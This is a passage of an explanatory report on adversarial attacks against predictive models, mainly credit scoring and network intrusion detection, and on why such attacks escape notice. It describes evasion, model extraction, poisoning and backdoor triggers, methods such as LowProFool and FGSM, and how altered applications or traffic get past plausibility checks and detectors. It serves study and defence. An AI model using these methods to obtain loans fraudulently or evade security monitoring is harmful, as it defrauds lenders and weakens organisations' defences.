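# How attacks on predictive models in finance, network security, medicine and industry escape notice

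## Predictive models, the attacks on them, and what it takes to notice one

A predictive model takes the facts of a case and returns a score, a class or a number. Its developer fits it to past cases with known results, and an organisation then runs it on new ones. A bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will default on a loan. In network security, a model labels each connection as harmless or as an intrusion. In medical imaging, a model gives the probability that a scan shows a tumour. In a factory, a model uses vibration and temperature readings to predict how long a bearing will last. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes such systems from generative AI, which produces text and images on request. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives credit underwriting as an example of predictive AI. Its draft *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems*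 (2026) describes a model that predicts machine failures from sensor data and issues work orders for preventive maintenance.

A predictive model under attack usually keeps running and returns answers in the normal form, but some are wrong in ways that benefit the attacker. Whether anybody notices depends on the checks around the model, such as a lender's rules for rejecting implausible applications, a hospital radiologist who reads the same scan, or a plant's sensor alarms. Some organisations also run detection software, test the model before deployment and monitor it afterwards.

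Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. The closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary is in NIST report AI 100-2e2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The report classifies attacks on predictive models by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goals, control and knowledge. An availability attack disrupts the model for everyone who relies on it, an integrity attack makes it produce the outputs the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. The report has a separate taxonomy for generative systems, which includes the jailbreak, a prompt that makes a conversational model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

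Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, object that the taxonomy's categories overlap, so that model poisoning alone carries three identifiers. They sort attacks by technique instead. NIST's project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the taxonomy among the foundations of the agency's security controls. The page's title follows an executive order of September 2026 that replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage.

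### The attacks on a model with two features

Suppose a lender's model uses only two features. The applicant declares the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments, and a credit bureau supplies the number of late payments in the past two years. The risk score is the debt share in percentage points plus ten for each late payment, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 60 or more. On a chart with one feature on each axis, the cutoff is a straight line with approvals on one side and refusals on the other.

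An applicant with a debt share of 45% and two late payments scores 65 and is refused a loan. If she declares 39% instead, she scores 59 and gets the loan. This is evasion, which means deliberately changing an input to a deployed model so that the model gives a wrong output. The changed input, in this case her application, is called an adversarial example.

How easily she arrives at 39% depends on her access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, here the two weights and the cut-off, and can work out the smallest sufficient change by hand. Against a neural network, attackers use calculus to find the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, so she has to submit trial applications and see which ones pass. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for cases in between, such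 as when an attacker knows a network's architecture but not its parameters. They class adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, as white-box. They also report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and that some attackers train a substitute model, attack it, and use the result against the real one.

An attacker can use trial applications to work out the model itself, which is called model extraction. Suppose the lender answers only yes or no, and refusals start at a debt share of 60% for applicants with no late payments and 50% for applicants with one. These two points determine the line between approval and refusal. If the lender also returns the score, three well-chosen applications are enough to recover the formula, because it has three unknowns (two weights and a constant). Extraction causes no wrong decisions, so the only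 sign the lender might notice is an odd run of queries. But it often prepares for another attack, because a good copy gives the attacker nearly white-box access. According to Vassilev and colleagues, larger models can't be copied exactly, and attackers settle for a substitute that performs about as well.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker either inserts or alters training records (data poisoning) or changes the model's weights (model poisoning), for instance as the supplier of a ready-made model. An attacker might plant several hundred false records of heavily indebted borrowers who repaid. When the lender refits the model, the cut-off moves from 60 to 70, and everyone in between gets a loan that a model trained on clean data would have refused. A subtler attacker plants a few records around a single profile. If the model is flexible enough to bend its boundary around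 them, it approves that applicant and hardly anyone else. Vassilev and colleagues call this targeted poisoning, to distinguish it from availability poisoning, which degrades the model on all cases.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. An applicant with seven late payments scores at least 70 whatever debt she declares, so evasion cannot help her. But suppose an attacker has planted training records in which borrowers with many late payments and a declared debt share of exactly 13.7% all repaid. A flexible model fitted to these records approves applicants with many late payments if they declare a share very close to 13.7%, so anyone who knows the number can use it to get approved. Ordinary test applications almost never have this combination, so measured accuracy hardly changes. The attacker usually needs control over both the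 training data and the later input. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* describes draft guidance that banks should verify third-party models, because a backdoor could manipulate credit scoring or fraud detection.

### Four ways of escaping notice

An attack can get past the checks in four ways, and a remedy for one of them often does nothing about the rest.

The altered input may look normal to a person. Vassilev and colleagues describe image attacks in which the change is too small for a human to see, so a viewer still recognises the original class while the classifier assigns another. On a loan form, the change can be visible and still go unnoticed, because a debt share of 39% is unremarkable and the loan officer has no true value to compare it with.

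The input may look normal to a statistical test, which compares it with past inputs. The test's result can differ from a person's judgment. Faint noise that no radiologist would notice can stand out in the pixel statistics of a scan, while an application in which each number is ordinary can make an experienced officer suspicious because the salary does not fit the job. Attackers can also change what a test treats as normal. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that real attacks later pass as normal.

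In other cases nobody can tell that an output is wrong until the outcome label, the later fact that shows whether the prediction was right, becomes available. A default may come a year after the loan. Some labels never become available. A refused applicant cannot default, and a patient whose scan the model has cleared will probably not have a biopsy. In NIST's maintenance example, the operator updates the model from the maintenance that machines turned out to need, but if the crew replaces a part early, nobody learns when it would have failed.

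Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, give some idea of how much a visible outcome helps in noticing failures, though in a setting without attackers. They had AI agents write programs for games and computing tasks, changed the environment so that many of the programs failed, and counted the failures that each monitor left unreported. In three of their five domains, a simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half the usual number missed 7 to 9% of the failures. In a fourth, the program had to compile a daily report and could not observe whether the report was correct. The rule could not run there, and a general monitor built on records of normal runs missed 61% of the failures, compared with 0 to 18% in the other three. The format of the data may account for part of that difference, since the changes in the fourth domain affected details that the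 monitor did not record. Lending is still closer to the report than to the games, at least for the first months of a loan, when the lender cannot yet observe whether it will be repaid.

Finally, people may see the failure and attribute it to ordinary error, since every predictive model makes mistakes. If 5% of approved loans default in a normal year, a lender with 1,000 loans expects 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the loans are independent. Ten extra defaults from fraud would be hard to distinguish from that normal variation. An analyst would look for the cause of a larger jump, but could still attribute it to something innocent, such as a recession or a new group of customers.

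One attack can escape notice in all four ways. The applicant who declares 39% submits a plausible form, and her figure is well within the usual range. She does not default for a year, and when she does, there are fifty other defaults besides hers.

### Detectability

Detectability is the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate within a stated time. The detection rate is the share of attacks for which a check raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases for which it does. The false-alarm rate matters because a check that raises an alarm on every case detects every attack. Time matters because a bank that waits for defaults will eventually find many of its bad loans, but only after it has lost the money. A usable claim would be that a check catches 60% of altered applications, at a 1% false-alarm rate, before the bank pays out.

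Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that researchers evaluate almost all backdoor defences only on backdoored models, and do not report how often the defences flag clean ones. A detection rate can be misleading by itself. In the three domains where the general monitor of Cao and colleagues missed few failures, it also raised an alarm on 52 to 69% of the programs that kept working after a change.

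### The limit on every test

However ingenious the check, one inequality binds it:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance between normal and attacked data

Total variation distance measures how far apart two populations are. A yes-or-no statement about a case, such as "the declared debt share is between 20% and 40%", may hold more often in one population than in the other. The distance between normal and attacked cases is the largest gap in frequency that any such statement can produce. It runs from 0, when the two populations are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. The inequality follows because "this case sets off the alarm" is one such statement. It holds for attacked cases at the detection rate and for normal cases at the false-alarm rate, so the gap between those rates cannot exceed the distance. At a distance of 0.2, a check with 1% false alarms catches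 at most 21% of attacks.

The result is much older than the current interest in AI security. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives it from a lemma of the statistician Lucien Le Cam and uses it to study when it is possible to tell machine-written text from human writing, though the argument doesn't depend on the data being text.

The 21% is an upper limit, and the best available check may fall far short of it. Suppose that honest and altered loan applications differ only in their declared debt shares, which occur in proportions as follows.

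| Declared debt share | Honest applications | Altered applications |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 20% to 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Over 40% | 30% | 20% |

The largest gap is in the middle band, which contains 60% of dishonest applications and 40% of honest ones, so the distance is 0.2. A lender who flags the whole band reaches the limit exactly but accuses 40% of honest applicants. To reduce false alarms to 1%, the lender can flag only one in forty applications from that band, which catches 1.5% of the attacks, and no other rule with that false alarm rate catches more. The lender could catch 21% if the difference were concentrated in a range that is rare among honest applicants. This would happen if, for example, 1% of honest applicants and 21% of dishonest ones declared a debt share under 5%, and the two groups were alike in everything else.

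This looseness is worst at low false-alarm rates, which are the ones organisations can tolerate. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) describes the geometry. When the best check's detection rate is plotted against its false-alarm rate, the line of slope one that touches the curve from above meets the vertical axis at a height equal to the total variation distance. Away from the point of contact, the curve can lie far below the line. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) computes an extreme case for tests of whether a particular record was in a model's training data. With a distance limit of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the ceiling on the detection rate is 10.1%, but the optimal test achieves only between 0.22% and 0.24%.

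Many papers summarise a detector by the area under this curve, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random normal one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The area cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the distance. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) concludes that an area above 0.9 needs a distance above 0.5. At a distance of 0.2, the area is at most 0.68.

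The distance for a given attack depends on what the check observes. A lender learns little from a declared debt share of 39% alone, but comparing it with the applicant's bank statements may be enough to tell whether it is false. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that the built-in checks in their programs examined too few of the relations in the execution records. Most of the misses disappeared when they added 32 more relations, even when they chose these at random.

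The attacker, by contrast, wants the altered input to resemble normal ones, but it must still produce the wrong output. The applicant therefore cannot stay at a score of 65. Moving to 59 makes her stand out only if few honest people have that score.

The checker must also know what attacked data look like to reach the best detection rate that the data allow, and real checkers seldom do. Pichler and colleagues study a checker who knows the clean training data perfectly but knows nothing about the attacker's method. They prove that when there are infinitely many possible records, every such detector does no better than chance against some combination of clean data and attack, even if clean and attacked data must differ by a fixed amount. The theorem rules out a detector that works against every attack, but they note that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

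### One wrong decision or thousands

A fraudster who wants a single large loan needs only one wrong decision, but a ring that takes out many small loans needs thousands, as does a saboteur who wants a factory to stop trusting its failure forecasts. This difference matters for detection because evidence accumulates across cases. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total variation distance between batches of independent cases approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow, provided that single cases differ at all. The number of cases needed for reliable detection grows as the inverse square of the single-case distance. Leaving constants aside, this means roughly 25 cases at a distance of 0.2 and 10,000 at a distance of 0.01.

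Their calculation assumes that the checker knows which cases belong together, such as the posts of one social media account, but tampered records usually arrive mixed with honest ones. For that situation, Pichler and colleagues show that in any test for tampering with a training set, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate cannot exceed the expected number of tampered records multiplied by the distance between a tampered record and a clean one. This bound does not depend on the size of the training set. With five tampered records at a distance of 0.02 each, the product is 0.1, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate has at most an 11% chance of detecting the tampering. With a thousand tampered records at the same distance, the product is 20, which sets no limit on detection because the difference between the two rates can never exceed 1.

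Bad outcomes also become easier to detect as they add up. Ten extra defaults among 1,000 loans would go unnoticed, but a hundred extra would be more than 14 standard deviations above the expected number, and the lender would notice the increase and debate its cause. This is why Vassilev and colleagues say that monitoring standard performance measures usually reveals availability poisoning, but describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. A targeted attack or a backdoor may affect only a few decisions a year.

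An attack that needs only one wrong decision can still leave many records if the attacker had to find a working input by trial and error. A loan applicant with black-box access to the lender's model may have to submit hundreds of trial applications before one passes. If she has white-box access, she doesn't need to submit any trials, so the lender sees only the final application.

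## Plausibility checks on loan applications

### From the form to the decision

A loan applicant fills in a form with her income, job, address and the purpose of the loan. The lender adds her credit bureau file, which lists her debts, card balances, credit limits and late payments. From both, the lender calculates further figures, such as the share of her income that goes to debt payments, and passes everything to the model. It compares the model's score with a cutoff.

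The applicant can write whatever she likes on the form, but to change her credit bureau file she would have to deceive the bureau or the creditors who report to it. The lender can verify some of what she writes with documents such as payslips or bank statements, but this costs money and delays the decision, so the lender may do it for only some applications. For the rest it relies on plausibility rules. A range rule rejects impossible or very unusual values, such as an age of 120. A consistency rule compares related fields, so a 25-year-old who claims fifteen years with the same employer would fail it.

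### Why "too small to see" does not carry over from images

An attack on an image can go unnoticed if its changes are small. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, give two reasons why tables differ. Unlike pixels, the fields of a table are not interchangeable, and it takes expertise to judge which class a record belongs to or whether somebody has altered it.

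*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang et al., 2024) argues that people notice changes in tables more easily than in images. It shows a photograph of a koala that looks untouched after an attack, next to a diabetes patient's record in which the altered numbers are easy to spot. But the paper's readers can compare both versions of the record, while a loan officer sees only the one the applicant submitted. Even a large change can therefore go unnoticed if the resulting form is believable, though a lender can catch a small one by checking that field.

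Ballet and colleagues build this into a measure. They assume that an expert looks hardest at the fields that matter most for the decision, and give each field a weight for the attention it is likely to get. If r₁ to rₙ are the changes to the fields and v₁ to vₙ the weights, the perceptibility of an attack is

d(r) = (v₁r₁)² + (v₂r₂)² + … + (vₙrₙ)²

Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 and time at the current address a weight of 0.1, with both fields scaled from 0 to 1. Raising income by 0.1 adds 0.0081 to the measure, while raising time at the address by 0.5 adds 0.0025. The change in time at the address is five times as large but counts as less than a third as visible.

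The LowProFool attack starts from the true application and changes it in small steps. Each step moves the model's output towards approval, with a penalty on the weighted size of the change. The program then resets any value outside the range found in the data to the nearest limit. It keeps the least perceptible version that reverses the decision. A range rule based on the same data would pass all of these versions.

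The tests used four credit datasets with 250 test cases each. LowProFool reversed the decision in 86% of cases on one dataset and in 94 to 97% on the others. DeepFool, an older attack designed to find the smallest change that reverses a decision, succeeded in nearly all cases. LowProFool made larger changes overall, but by the weighted measure they were 20 to 60% smaller than DeepFool's. On three datasets, LowProFool's weighted change was also much smaller than the distance from the original application to the most similar real one. On the fourth, the Australian Credit data, it was about four times larger.

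LowProFool was designed to minimise this measure, so it is expected to do well on it. The weights are also a guess about what people would notice. Ballet and colleagues set them by how strongly each field correlates with the outcome, and no loan officer looked at the altered applications.

### Fraud analysts who never saw the cases

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), an early study of fraud detection, has the same gap. The Sony researchers adapted three attacks designed for images to a German dataset of 1,000 loan applications and treated the rejected applications as fraud. They assumed that investigators would mainly check 10 of the 20 fields, and that an applicant could not alter four others, including age and credit history. Their distance measure penalised changes to the checked fields.

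Each of the three attacks got the model to accept all 82 applications it had correctly rejected. With the new measure, the most conspicuous attack changed 214 checked fields instead of 592, or fewer than three per application instead of about seven. In one case, changing only the checking account field, from the code for a small positive balance to the code for no account, lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the cutoff of 0.192. Cartella and colleagues call such examples highly imperceptible, but they did not ask analysts to judge them. A bank that held the account itself would know the answer was false.

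They also sent 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a fraud detection system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six without human review. They withheld further details for confidentiality, so it is unknown how many of the other 38 a reviewer would have stopped. The six show that altered transactions can get past a working system, but because no analyst reviewed them, they are little evidence of what analysts notice.

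### How many fields change, how far, and whether they still agree

Later work breaks visibility down into separate properties. The 2024 paper by He and colleagues proposes seven. A lender, who has only the submitted form, could use only some of them as checks.

| Property | What it measures | Can the lender check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | How far the values moved | No, the original is missing |
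| Sparsity | How many fields changed | No, the original is missing |
| Deviation | How large the change is compared with the normal variation in the data | Not directly, though the lender can test whether the form itself is unusual |
| Sensitivity | How far fields with a narrow range of values moved | No, the original is missing |
| Immutability | Whether fixed facts, such as age, changed | Only against another record |
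| Feasibility | Whether each value is possible | Yes |
| Interdependency | Whether related fields agree, such as age and age group | Yes |

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison so far, measures only the first four. It covers five attacks, four kinds of model and eleven datasets, none of them about credit, and finds a trade-off between success and visibility. Three of the attacks limit how much any single field changes but spread their changes across many fields. They often fooled the models, but on purely numerical datasets they typically altered 80 to 100% of the fields. On a census dataset of personal incomes, nearly all their changes counted as outliers. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack keep the total change small. On the same census dataset, 20 to 46% of DeepFool's changes were outliers, as were 14 to 34% of the Carlini–Wagner attack's. DeepFool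 usually combined high success with low visibility, while the Carlini–Wagner attack often stayed hidden but failed to change the prediction.

The ranking depends partly on how the benchmark combines its four measures. It takes their harmonic mean, which is pulled towards the smallest value. Low values mean a well-hidden attack, so one very good result can mask three bad ones. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.01 is about 0.04.

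Some of the altered records could not have come from an online form that accepts one answer per question. The census dataset has eight fields with fixed categories, such as occupation, which the model receives as 99 yes-or-no columns. Changing one answer turns one column off and another on, so changing all eight answers alters only 16 columns. One of the attacks, projected gradient descent, altered about half of the 99.

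Consistency rules can catch alterations even when each value is plausible on its own. Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 a month and declares that 39% of it, or $1,560, goes to debt payments. If the credit bureau's file shows payments of $1,640, the two figures conflict. The rule is strong here because one figure comes from outside the form, whereas an applicant who supplied both could change them together.

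### The Lending Club study

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test on loans. They trained logistic regression models, neural networks and transformers adapted to tables to predict which borrowers would default. The data were 396,030 loans from Lending Club, an American platform on which individuals lent to one another.

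The four attacks could change only fields that the researchers thought an applicant could manipulate. These were annual income, the ratio of debt payments to income, the balance owed on cards and other revolving credit, the share of the credit limit in use, the loan's purpose and the zip code. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of fixed size in the most damaging direction, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. Both could move a number by up to a tenth of its range. DeepFool makes the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, and salt-and-pepper noise randomly pushes some values to their extremes. The first three require access to the model's internals, and the researchers used them to make defaulters look like borrowers who would repay.

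The defence was adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered cases to the training data with their correct outcomes; here, one case in five was altered. The table gives the transformer's results. The first number in each cell is the area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks defaulters as riskier than borrowers who repaid. The second is the share of defaulters the model flagged. Results for PGD attacks were almost identical to those for FGSM.

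| Altered cases in training | Unaltered test | FGSM test | DeepFool test | Salt-and-pepper test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905, 76% | 0.868, 66% | 0.856, 51% | 0.864, 74% |
| FGSM | 0.901, 68% | 0.980, 94% | 0.894, 65% | 0.858, 66% |
| PGD | 0.902, 74% | 0.976, 94% | 0.911, 73% | 0.861, 72% |
| DeepFool | 0.903, 72% | 0.894, 71% | 0.907, 71% | 0.864, 71% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904, 73% | 0.864, 63% | 0.853, 47% | 0.879, 70% |
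| Mixture | 0.903, 75% | 0.979, 95% | 0.917, 76% | 0.875, 73% |

Without the defence, DeepFool cut the share of defaulters that the transformer flagged from 76% to 51%. In an appendix that averages over further cross-validation runs, the share after the attack is 60%. The other models lost a similar amount of ranking ability under FGSM, with the area under the curve falling from 0.904 to 0.862 for logistic regression and from 0.901 to 0.873 for the neural network.

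Training on FGSM or PGD raised the area under the curve against those two attacks to about 0.95 for logistic regression, 0.95 to 0.96 for the neural network and 0.98 for the transformer. Unexpectedly, these figures are higher than the models reached on honest applications. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attacks shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Since the attacks targeted defaulters, the shift identifies them. An applicant who exaggerates by a different amount may not show the same pattern, and a good borrower who exaggerates might be mistaken for a defaulter.

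The gain from training on FGSM or PGD did not carry over to salt-and-pepper noise. Those models scored between 0.852 and 0.861 on it, no better than models without adversarial training. Training on the noise helped slightly against it but did not help against FGSM. For the transformer and the neural network, training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection across attacks.

On honest applications, training the transformer on FGSM raised its overall accuracy from 82.4% to 84.6% but reduced the share of defaulters it flagged from 76% to 68%. Accuracy rose because about four in five borrowers repaid, and the defended model wrongly flagged fewer of them. A lender could probably recover most of the missed defaulters by moving the cutoff, since the area under the curve barely changed.

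Repeating the experiment on data from Prosper, another American lending platform, gave the same general pattern with a weaker model. FGSM attacks reduced the neural network's area under the curve from 0.698 to 0.588, and DeepFool reduced it to 0.545, close to random guessing. Training on FGSM examples raised the area under the curve during FGSM attacks to 0.811. Salt-and-pepper noise had little effect, with or without training.

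How well these attacks would work at a real lender depends on which fields the applicant can edit. The study treats the card balance and the share of the limit in use as self-reported. If a lender takes both from a credit bureau's file instead, the applicant cannot edit them, and the attacks have two fewer numbers to change. The four numbers also form two arithmetically linked pairs. A balance of $6,000 at 60% of the limit implies a limit of $10,000. If an attack lowers the share to 50% and leaves the balance alone, the implied limit becomes $12,000, which would not match the bureau's file. Similarly, a change in income should change the ratio of debt payments to income. The attacks do not keep these pairs consistent, so simple rules might catch many of the altered applications. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend such rules, along with checks against outside sources, but test neither. They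 acknowledge that their attacks do not fully reflect lenders' verification.

### An overstated income

The lender in the earlier example adds ten points to an applicant's debt share for each late payment and refuses anyone at 60 or above. It could stop asking applicants for their debt share and instead calculate it from the monthly income on the form and the debt payments in the bureau's file. An applicant could then no longer simply report a false share, but she could still lower it by overstating her income.

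An applicant earns $4,000 a month, pays $1,640 a month towards her debts and has two late payments. Her debt payments take up 41% of her income, so she would score 61 and narrowly miss approval. She reports a monthly income of $4,300 instead. The lender accepts any income between $1,000 and $20,000 that is no more than 50% above the usual pay for the stated job, and her figure passes easily.

| Entry | Source | Lender's file | Truth |
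|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Form | $4,300 | $4,000 |
| Monthly debt payments | Bureau | $1,640 | $1,640 |
| Late payments | Bureau | 2 | 2 |
| Debt share | Calculated | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| Score | Model | 58.1 | 61.0 |
| Decision | Lender | Approved | Refused |

The entries in the lender's file are consistent with each other and identical to those of an honest applicant who earns $4,300, so no model or detection software that uses only these entries can tell the two applicants apart. The lender needs other evidence, such as a payslip or confirmation from the employer.

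Even with the payslip, a lender can miss the overstatement. Stated and documented incomes often differ for innocent reasons, such as overtime or a recent raise, so a lender may accept any figure within 10% of the payslip. Her 7.5% overstatement would pass. The lender would catch it by rescoring the application with the documented $4,000, which gives a score of 61.

The lender could ask for proof of income only where an income 10% lower would turn an approval into a refusal. With an income of $3,870, the applicant's debt share would be 42.4% and her score 62.4, so she would have to send a payslip. Another applicant with the same income and debts but no late payments would score 42.4 even at the lower income and could skip the check. The rule covers only overstatements of up to about a tenth, so detecting larger ones still depends on the range rules or occasional full verification.

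### Nobody complains about a wrong approval

Suppose the lender makes the opposite mistake and refuses an applicant because it has recorded her income as $3,400 when it is $4,300. She has a reason to find out why, and in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific reasons. If the lender tells her that her debts are too high for her income, she can send her payslips and ask it to reconsider. Her complaint may also help the lender find a fault that affects other applicants.

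An applicant who got her loan by reporting an income of $4,300 when she earned $4,000 has no reason to complain, and the lender has no reason to reopen a file that looks normal. Almost all the errors that an evasion attack on a credit model produces are wrongful approvals like this one, because the attacker's purpose is to get approved. A lender that judges its model by the complaints it receives will therefore learn about wrongful refusals but miss the approvals that an attacker obtained.

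Defaults take a long time to appear, and they do not reliably reveal false incomes. A borrower with a true score of 61 is probably only slightly riskier than one at 59, and most such borrowers may well repay. If they do, the lender never learns that the income was false. To estimate how often this happens, the lender would have to verify the incomes of a random sample of approved applicants, including those whose files raise no suspicion.

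### The objection that ordinary lies are enough

The applicant in the example guessed, without using machine learning, that a higher income would help, as almost anyone would. One can fairly object that research on adversarial examples describes an elaborate way to do what borrowers can already do by misstating their finances, and that lenders should worry about misreporting in general.

The objection seems right for a single applicant and an obvious field such as income. LowProFool requires access to the model and its data, which few borrowers have. None of the studies discussed here compares its attacks with the lies ordinary applicants would tell, so they don't show how much the technique adds. The closest comparison is with random changes in the Lending Club study. Salt-and-pepper noise hurt the transformer's ranking of borrowers about as much as FGSM did, but the model still flagged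 74% of defaulters, against 66% under FGSM. The noise mostly made good borrowers look bad. An applicant who lies about her income doesn't change it at random, though, because she already knows which direction helps.

The technique is more useful when it is not obvious which way to change an answer. Few applicants would guess that claiming to have no checking account could improve their chances, as it did in the German data. An organised group could also fit a substitute model once and use it to prepare many applications, changing only the fields it expects the lender to ignore. Cartella and colleagues used a substitute model of this kind to produce the six transactions that they got through a commercial system.

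Checking a stated income of $4,300 against a payslip for $4,000 reveals the discrepancy whether the applicant guessed the false figure or calculated it. The studies show that adversarial training helps against the kinds of computed change included in the training data, but nobody has shown that it helps against false figures that people make up themselves.

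## Missed alerts in network intrusion detection

When an attacker gets past an intrusion detector, the detector raises no alert, so nobody opens a case. This leaves the security team with less evidence than a lender that approves an application with an overstated income, because the lender still has the application on file and can check it later.

### From packets to alerts

Suppose malware on an accountant's laptop copies customer records to a server outside the company. The records travel in packets, which are small blocks of data with addresses and other delivery information. Monitoring software groups the packets between the laptop and the server into a flow and calculates the flow's features, such as its duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, and the average time between packets. It rescales these numbers and passes some of them to the model, which returns a score.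 If the score is above a cutoff, the detector raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to investigate.

Many detectors compare traffic with signatures, or patterns taken from known attacks, without using a model. Signatures cause few false alarms but cannot recognise new attacks, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026). Anomaly detectors instead flag traffic that differs from normal. They can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms, and researchers turned to machine learning to make them more accurate.

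### A thousand alerts, about twenty of them real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a site with a few dozen workstations and one security officer who has other duties. Its computers log 1,000,000 events a day. Two intrusions occur each day and each affects about ten events, so the base rate is about 20 in a million. These events are entries in the computers' own logs, but the same arithmetic applies to network flows.

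Take a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

| | Events per day | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 20 | 19.8 |
| Normal | 999,980 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,020 |

Only 1.9% of the alerts are real. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

share of alerts that are real = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Detecting every attack would add only 0.2 real alerts a day. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would leave 10 false alerts a day alongside the 20 real ones, so about two thirds of alerts would be real. Axelsson calculates that at this false-alarm rate, 58% of alerts would be real even if the detector caught only 70% of attacks.

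Frequent false alarms can also lead analysts to ignore real ones. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. He also cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to it going off by mistake.

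If an attacker hides one of the day's twenty attack events, the total number of alerts drops from about 1,020 to 1,019. The number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 32 if they are independent, so even hiding all twenty events would cause a drop well within the normal variation. A team that tracks the number of alerts therefore can't tell that anything is wrong.

The absence of an alert is equally uninformative. An event that raises no alert from this detector has a 99.99998% probability of being harmless. If the detector stopped catching any attacks, the figure would still be 99.998%. Both numbers look reassuring because nearly all events are harmless.

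### Numbers in a table and packets on a network

Researchers can test evasion with a feature-space attack, in which they edit the row of numbers (the features) that the model receives. In a problem-space attack, they alter the traffic itself and let the monitoring software calculate the features.

Suppose the malware sends 240,000 bytes in 10 seconds, or 24,000 bytes per second. A feature-space attack might lower the speed to 8,000 bytes per second and leave the byte count and duration unchanged. No real connection could produce that combination. If the malware sent the data at 8,000 bytes per second, the transfer would take 30 seconds, and the model might flag the longer duration. The gaps between packets would change as well. Researchers call such unintended changes side-effect features.

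Other features are also constrained. A field that records whether a flag is set can only be 0 or 1, and some protocol numbers have no meaning. Some features come from the server's replies, which the attacker often cannot control. The receiving computer discards packets with faulty headers, and changing a packet's content may destroy the command that made it harmful. An attacker who found feature values that evade the detector would still have to construct traffic that produces those values and carries out the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy add that the attacker would need to know which features the detector uses and how it rescales them, which an outsider rarely knows.

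Most published attacks on intrusion detectors are nevertheless feature-space attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) notes that researchers often assume the altered feature values correspond to possible traffic, which may be false. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) express the same reservation about their own results, which they treat as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that an attacker could send every altered flow.

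Some researchers have worked with traffic directly. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) claimed the first practical attack of this kind in which the attacker has limited or no knowledge of the model. So evasion with real traffic is possible in experiments, but a high success rate in feature space doesn't show how often such evasion would work.

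### Does retraining protect a detector?

elShehaby and Matrawy first published their case against the practicality of evasion in June 2023 and revised it in March 2026. Besides the obstacles above, they argue that a detector's owner may retrain it regularly, or whenever a drift test shows that traffic has changed. An attacker's knowledge of the model would then soon be out of date.

To test this, they trained three detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public collection of simulated normal and attack traffic. The detectors were a fully connected neural network, a convolutional network, and a support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary. They gave the attacker full white-box access and let it edit the features. They then retrained the detectors once a day on a mix of old and new data, without any adversarial examples, while the attacker kept using the gradients from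 the first day.

The table shows results for projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack from the credit studies. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rates are derived from the published accuracy and detection rates, given that the test data contained about equal numbers of attacks and normal flows.

| Detector | No attack | Attack before retraining | One day later | Two days later |
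|---|---|---|---|---|
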